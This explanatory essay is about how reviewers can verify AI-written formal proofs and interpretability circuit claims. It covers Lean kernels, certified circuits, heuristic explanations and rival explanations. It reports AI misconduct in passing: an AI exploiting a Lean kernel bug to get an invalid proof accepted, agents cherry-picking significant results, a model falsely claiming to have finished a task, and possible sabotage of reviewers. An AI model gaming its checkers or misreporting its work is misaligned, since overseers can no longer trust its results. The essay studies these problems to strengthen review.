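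Even so, people have far less to read than before. The 5,600 lines are about one for every 7,700 lines of Axiom's project.

Readers also have to check that the formal theorem matches the one the paper claims to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

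Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. It lists four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem in the editor | Catches unfinished steps in the theorem's own proof |
| List of the axioms (basic assumptions) used | Catches unfinished steps elsewhere and invented assumptions |
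| Running the stored proof through the kernel again | Catches code that recorded a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| Comparator, a tool that runs several kernels on a statement written in advance | Catches altered statements, and proofs that exploit a bug in one kernel |

After all four, people still have to trust the logic, the tools and their own reading of the statement. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) cites earlier proofs that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an extra axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent.

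The kernel can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions and that the disproof exploited this. The disproof also passed a week-old version of Nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug in Nanoda. An AI that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work will sometimes find a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof.

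In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) concluded that second checkers offer too little benefit for the effort. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, De Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker Nanoda caught all of them. This supports using independent checkers, but researchers were deliberately looking for these mistakes, so nobody knows how often a second checker would help with ordinary proofs.

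Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also wrote a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but that the current method of using external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory even on the ordinary check of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

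### Where the comparison with circuits fails

A kernel can check much less of a mechanism claim than of a theorem. "These heads copy the name that appears once" has no agreed formal version, and choosing an intervention to test it already requires interpreting it. The claim also holds only approximately, and no rule of logic determines whether the IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% is enough. It is also about sentences that people might write, which have no formal definition. A kernel could confirm that a circuit scores at least 80% on 100 listed sentences, but a replay already confirms that.

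A reviewer of a formal proof can ignore how the agent found it. Several of Claude's early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed, for example, but those failures don't affect whether the final proof is valid. Reviewing a mechanism claim also requires the trace of the agent's work, because failed ablations weaken a claim about a circuit.

Formal proof and interpretability also have different aims. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result. People already knew the theorem was true, and the formal proof made them more certain. Interpretability researchers want to understand a network, so a certificate that nobody could learn from would give them only part of what they need.

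Circuit reviewers could easily copy one part of the mathematicians' arrangement. Before anyone uses comparator, a trusted person writes the statement to prove and leaves a gap for the proof. A reviewer could likewise write a script that accepts a list of heads, ablates all the others using the three-name average, and prints the faithfulness score. The agent would supply only the list. The reviewer could trust the score without reading the agent's code, as long as the script used sentences the agent had never seen. This would test whether the 26 heads are sufficient, but not what they do.

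### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

A few researchers have tried to prove theorems about neural networks using knowledge of how the networks work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

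Running such a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, would prove exactly how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. The team therefore studied the models and found a simple mechanism. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. As a result, the largest number usually determines the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

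Each shorter proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates that accuracy, whatever the weights are. People only have to check the argument once, and a computer can then run the program on any model of that design.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
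|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The head's attending and copying can be studied separately, and order hardly matters | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the simple pattern in what the head attends to and copies | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force. It is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Much of the saving comes from checking only inputs with at most three different numbers and using the results to set limits for all other inputs.

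The guarantees get weaker because the mechanism doesn't explain everything in the weights. An ablation might average out the unexplained parts, but a proof has to assume that they take whatever values would make the model perform worst. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". In a network with many parts, these worst cases add up quickly even if the real errors are small and mostly cancel out, and the guarantee can fall to almost nothing.

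This is the closest thing interpretability has to a trusted kernel. An agent with a wrong theory of the model could get a low guarantee but never a false one, so a reviewer could use the result without trusting the agent. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because it may come from a clumsy proof of a correct mechanism. One change in how the sub-cubic proof handles the unexplained parts raised its guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. The theorem also covers only accuracy. It doesn't state that the head copies numbers, though the proof relies on this.

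These models have about 8,300 weights. GPT-2 small has roughly 15,000 times as many, plus MLP layers and 143 more attention heads, and frontier models are far larger. The task is also unusually well suited to proof, because people can list every possible input and know every right answer. Nobody can write down what theorem to prove about a frontier model's ordinary work.

### Circuits with a certificate

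*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies the circuit itself. It studies networks that classify images, and requires a circuit to give nearly the same output as the whole network for every image within a small distance of a given one. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so the method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses a program called a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount. The verifier covers all the images at once by calculating limits on the values that can occur in each layer.

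The researchers found a circuit by deleting components one at a time, as other tools do, but kept each deletion only if it passed the verifier's check. They compared this method with testing each deletion on sample images. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and larger units called filters for the other images.

| Images | Components in circuit: sampled, certified | Time: sampled, certified | Sampled circuits that hold for all nearby images |
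|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23 seconds, 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31 seconds, 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11 seconds, 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits hold for every nearby image, and on average they contain at most about three more components than the sampled circuits. Sampled circuits are therefore often only slightly too small, but tests on samples don't reveal this. Certifying a circuit takes thousands of times as long as sampling, but it needs no human time once someone has chosen the images, the distance and the permitted difference.

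A second kind of certificate deals with the choice of ablation. The verifier lets everything outside the circuit take any values that could arise from a chosen range of inputs, instead of fixing it at zero or an average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or average ablation passed this test, depending on the images and the method. Finding certified circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes. If this worked for language models, the agent in the invented report couldn't get a misleading result by averaging over the wrong sentences, but someone would still have to choose the range of inputs.

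The researchers also prove that when a circuit meets both conditions over suitable ranges of inputs, adding components can't break it. Deleting components one at a time then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The same search can't guarantee this under ordinary tests. A different circuit may still be smaller.

The networks come from standard tests for verifiers and are small compared with current models. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A certificate for a language model would also need a different definition of "nearby", because slightly changing an image's pixels doesn't change what it shows, but changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning.

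### Giving up proof for a good estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that something has no hidden structure. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, since nobody has found a pattern in them, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, a proof about a network has to rule out every way the unexplained parts might combine to spoil the result, even though they probably don't.

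ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which estimate what a network will do by treating its parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The estimate can change when someone finds more structure. A researcher working with ARC tried this on the same models that pick the largest number, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

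ARC also has a way to score an explanation, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how many unexplained choices the explanation contains and how surprising the behaviour remains once you know it. A bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a small logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true":

- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence, which makes 256 bits.
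- The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of 107.
- The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. Describing the matching gates takes 23 bits, and nothing is left to explain.

Scores like these could discourage agents from two common faults, inventing a special role for each of 26 heads and writing a vague report that leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. The first would be penalised for every role it added, and the second for what it left unexplained. But ARC calculated this example by hand for a circuit with a few dozen gates, and was still designing algorithms that could find and score explanations for real networks. Unlike a formal proof, a heuristic explanation can also be wrong because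 the agent overlooked something. If the agent missed the negative name movers, the estimate would be calculated as if they didn't exist and would stay wrong until somebody found them, so the reviewer would still need to know how hard the agent had looked.

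## What stays unverified after the checks

Suppose the invented report passes every check. All 40 records replay, the claims its conclusion depends on and the random sample hold up, a person has settled the critic's objections, and an independent rerun reaches the same conclusion. A reader who accepts the report still takes it on trust that the circuit works on sentences nobody tried, that no different explanation would have passed the same tests, and that the agent didn't leave out awkward results. If the conclusion is about how the model will behave, the reader also trusts the inference from 26 attention heads to that behaviour.

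### How far a passed test should raise belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 70% likely that three heads copy names, and runs a test that true claims pass 95% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 are true and 665 of those pass, while 300 are false and 90 of those pass. So if the claim passes, the probability that it is true is

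665 / (665 + 90) ≈ 88%

A second test of the same quality raises the share of passing claims that are true to 96%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It passes 632 of the remaining true claims and 27 of the false ones. But if false claims that passed the first test pass the second 80% of the time, 72 of them pass both and the share rises to only 90%. This could easily happen if both tests use the same average for their ablations, or if two language models with similar tendencies judge the report.

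More tests of the same kind may not help much. If a fifth of false claims would pass every such test, and true claims always passed, a belief that starts at 70% could not rise above 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 92%.

These rates are invented, and for most checks nobody has measured the real ones. Planting errors can give an estimate, but only for mistakes someone thought to plant. A rival explanation that makes the same prediction as the agent's claim passes the test exactly as often, so the test doesn't help tell the two apart.

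### Inputs, mechanisms and runs that the checks leave out

The IOI circuit, which researchers have studied for years, can still fail systematically on some ordinary sentences, according to work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested new circuits for the same task on variants of the sentences. A circuit found on plain two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on plain sentences, −0.41 on sentences with added filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on the filler sentences scored higher on the plain ones, at 0.33. All these scores are low, so they are weak evidence of how a good circuit would perform on sentences unlike those it was found on.

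An agent also finds only the kind of mechanism it looks for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that circuits are not the only option. In the 1990s, researchers described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time, as machines that move between a few states. What an agent finds also depends on the size of the parts it examines. In Li and Subramani's tests, circuits of attention heads and MLP layers looked much the same for every task. Circuits of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Even if everything an agent says about the heads behind a behaviour is true, heads may be the wrong parts to describe.

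The third gap is work that the agent dropped. A complete log includes abandoned runs, but not hypotheses that the agent rejected before running anything. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how much selection can distort results by giving four agents simulated data with no real effects and asking for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. When Miao and colleagues shuffled their immigration data to remove any real effect, agents with opposite opinions still reported opposite results.

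Researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a person, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct for selection. They rerun the agent on parts of the data and measure how often it picks the reported analysis, both overall and when that analysis looks favourable. They then multiply the p-value by the ratio of the second rate to the first. With a ratio of 2.4, for example, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. But it needs many runs and assumes the agent's habits are stable. It also needs a p-value, which many claims about circuits don't have.

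### Many explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could determine the values of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for mechanism claims similarly determine a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another looks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either.

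The team searched in both directions:

1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.
2. They went through each of the 85 circuits layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted each neuron's activations. A circuit had 536 complete readings on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
3. They then started from two procedures for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, so that every swap had the effect that the procedure predicts. They found 159 matches, with some for each procedure.

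One circuit from another XOR network had 24 readings, which conflict over the role of one neuron. In half of them, the neuron is "on" unless both inputs are 1, and in the other half it is "on" only if both inputs are 0. Its activation has three levels, for zero, one or two inputs that are 1, so its role depends on where the reader draws the line between "off" and "on". This neuron seems to carry a rough count that both labels simplify, but that doesn't explain why 85 different sets of neurons and connections all work.

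Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

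### Do the rivals matter?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that if two explanations both predict what a model does and help people control it, either is good enough. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. The reply is reasonable as long as people use an explanation only where someone has tested it. But two explanations that make the same predictions for every tested sentence may make different predictions for new ones, or suggest different ways to change the model.

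Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, so another option is a stricter standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks that an explanation match the network's causes and effects at every stage, not only at the output, though it accepts that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the reader's goals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends interchange tests by arguing that they find the variables people can use to control a system.

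Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even a perfect interchange score may not establish that a network follows the claimed procedure. The test needs a rule for reading the procedure's variables off the network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear rules, meaning weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any rule is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every procedure. They got a score of 100% on the IOI task from untrained language models with random weights. Accepting a high score therefore also means assuming that the network stores information in the simple form the test allows.

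Rival circuits also occur in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the IOI task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both circuits identified the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. The circuits from 20 such searches used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

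Two details weaken the result a little. When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of the model performed at about chance, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's connections, so the 96 shared connections may matter more than their number suggests. A more demanding test also rules out some of the rival circuits. With another search method, circuits overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to give the right answer, but by at least 34% when they had to match all of the model's output probabilities.

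The best reply to all this is that circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits for copying text, which the researchers had found using sets of common or rare words. The connections differed, but those found with one set of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the sets gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same methods did detect a difference in six small transformers trained to follow two distinct rules.

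In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested that reply on the IOI task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work. About half (7,561) gave a usable circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in GPT-2 small the behaviour arises. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41%), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28%). The circuits also tended to fail on different sentences, which counts against a single shared mechanism. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small did barely better than chance, so many were bad explanations. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, their statements still named different layers 27% of the time.

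Human researchers have had the same trouble. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly right. A reviewer can't rule out every rival explanation, but can name one or two and run a test for which the competing explanations predict different results, as Wang and colleagues did when they separated the effect of a name from the effect of its position in the sentence.

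### An effect that the network doesn't use

Some tests create the mechanism they appear to find, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found one in the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a weighted mix of a layer's activations that changes the model's answer when patched. DAS found a mix that seemed to carry the positions of the names in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

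This can happen in a layer with two activations. Suppose their values are (2, 0) on one sentence and (−2, 0) on another. The first activation differs between the sentences, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 on both sentences, though changing it could change the answer.

- Patching both activations from the first sentence into the second gives (2, 0). The answer stays the same, because the second activation is still 0.
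- Patching only their sum changes it from −2 to 2 and leaves the difference between them at −2. The activations become (0, 2), and the answer changes.

The second activation now has a value that it didn't have on either sentence. The patch has opened a route to the output that the model wasn't using, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. They don't reject DAS, since it also found a mix elsewhere in the model that held up in further experiments. Wu and colleagues replied that even the disputed explanations still predict and control the model's output. That is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but it doesn't show what the model does when nobody intervenes.

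As a simple safeguard, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests reporting the effect of patching the whole layer beside the effect of patching the learned part. In the example above, patching the whole layer has no effect. Patching only the difference between the activations gives (0, −2), which pushes the answer the other way and cancels the effect of patching the sum. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, in general, it is approximately true that a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. With film reviews and the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned mix moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of these excesses disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding it for larger effects. An agent that searches for the biggest effect is likely to run into the same problem.

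### From a circuit to a model's conduct

If the circuit is real, unique and correctly described, someone may want to conclude from it that a model is honest or safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in May 2026 that this step is especially hard to check. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals inside the network, and somebody has to judge how to interpret the results.

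They expect errors in agents' research to be harder to catch than errors in human research, mainly for three reasons:

- Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents share weights, training data and methods, so the same mistake can appear in many reports.

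The third reason is that a large body of evidence can look stronger than it is when all of it relies on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, all based on one theory of how agents behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless without it, then ten papers leave the same 10% risk as one.

The checks do not account for sabotage. An agent that deliberately deceived its reviewers would weaken every check that relies on material the agent chose or produced.

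The argument is weakest where it compares agents with people. Bowkis and colleagues cite agents' errors, such as GPT-5.5 falsely stating in 29% of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task. But they concede that many such errors are easy to catch for now, and they don't measure how human research compares. The best-known experiment on training for approval is also in doubt, because Chandna and colleagues found serious bugs in it. People also share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues themselves mention the aether, the medium for light waves that most 19th-century physicists believed in.

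Reviewers of circuits can also run their own ablation script on new sentences, which can expose a mistake they didn't notice in the report. The report's persuasiveness doesn't affect the score, and a strange mistake can lower it as easily as a familiar one. People and agents also miss different things, as Bai and colleagues found when they compared their evaluation agent with human experts.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest splitting hard judgements into easier ones, or training agents on tasks with known answers and hoping the skill carries over. They warn that some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and that nobody has a good method for combining results that may share errors. The replies above are convincing for claims about what named heads do on listed sentences, but much less so for the judgement that a model is safe to release, because no script can compute the answer and a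 mistake might be discovered only after release.

### How to state what is left to trust

A reviewed report should list what the reader still has to take on trust. The reviewer should write this list, because an agent can list only the gaps it has noticed.

Mahale recommends listing all the settings that a competent analyst could defend and reporting what share of them leads to the same claim. On the IOI task, 41% of the settings led to the most common claim, far below the 80% that Mahale's loosest standard requires. Lan and colleagues want reviewers to record which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. If one of these turns out to be wrong, readers can see what else is affected.

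For the invented report, the statement might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The reviewer tested two-person sentences in both name orders, but no sentences with three people. |
| Parts of the model | The reviewer ablated every head outside the circuit alone and in pairs, but not in larger groups. Nobody looked for an explanation in terms of features. |
| Sample | The reviewer tested 33 of the 66 ordinary claims and found no errors. |
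| Rival explanations | A swap test favoured "tracks the subject's place" over "tracks the subject's name". Nobody searched for a second circuit. |
| Choice of method | The conclusion holds in 19 of 24 versions of the ablation test. |
| Dropped work | The log contains 31 abandoned runs, and the reviewer read ten of them. |
| Shared sources of error | The agent, the critic and the rerun all used models from one company. |
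| Use | The evidence supports further research on this circuit. It does not support a decision about releasing a model. |
| Belief in the main conclusion | 70% before testing and 90% after two tests, if false claims that pass the first test pass the second 80% of the time. |

The last entry should include the assumed pass rates as well as the result. A reader who thinks the second test would pass false claims as often as true ones can then redo the calculation and stop at 88%.
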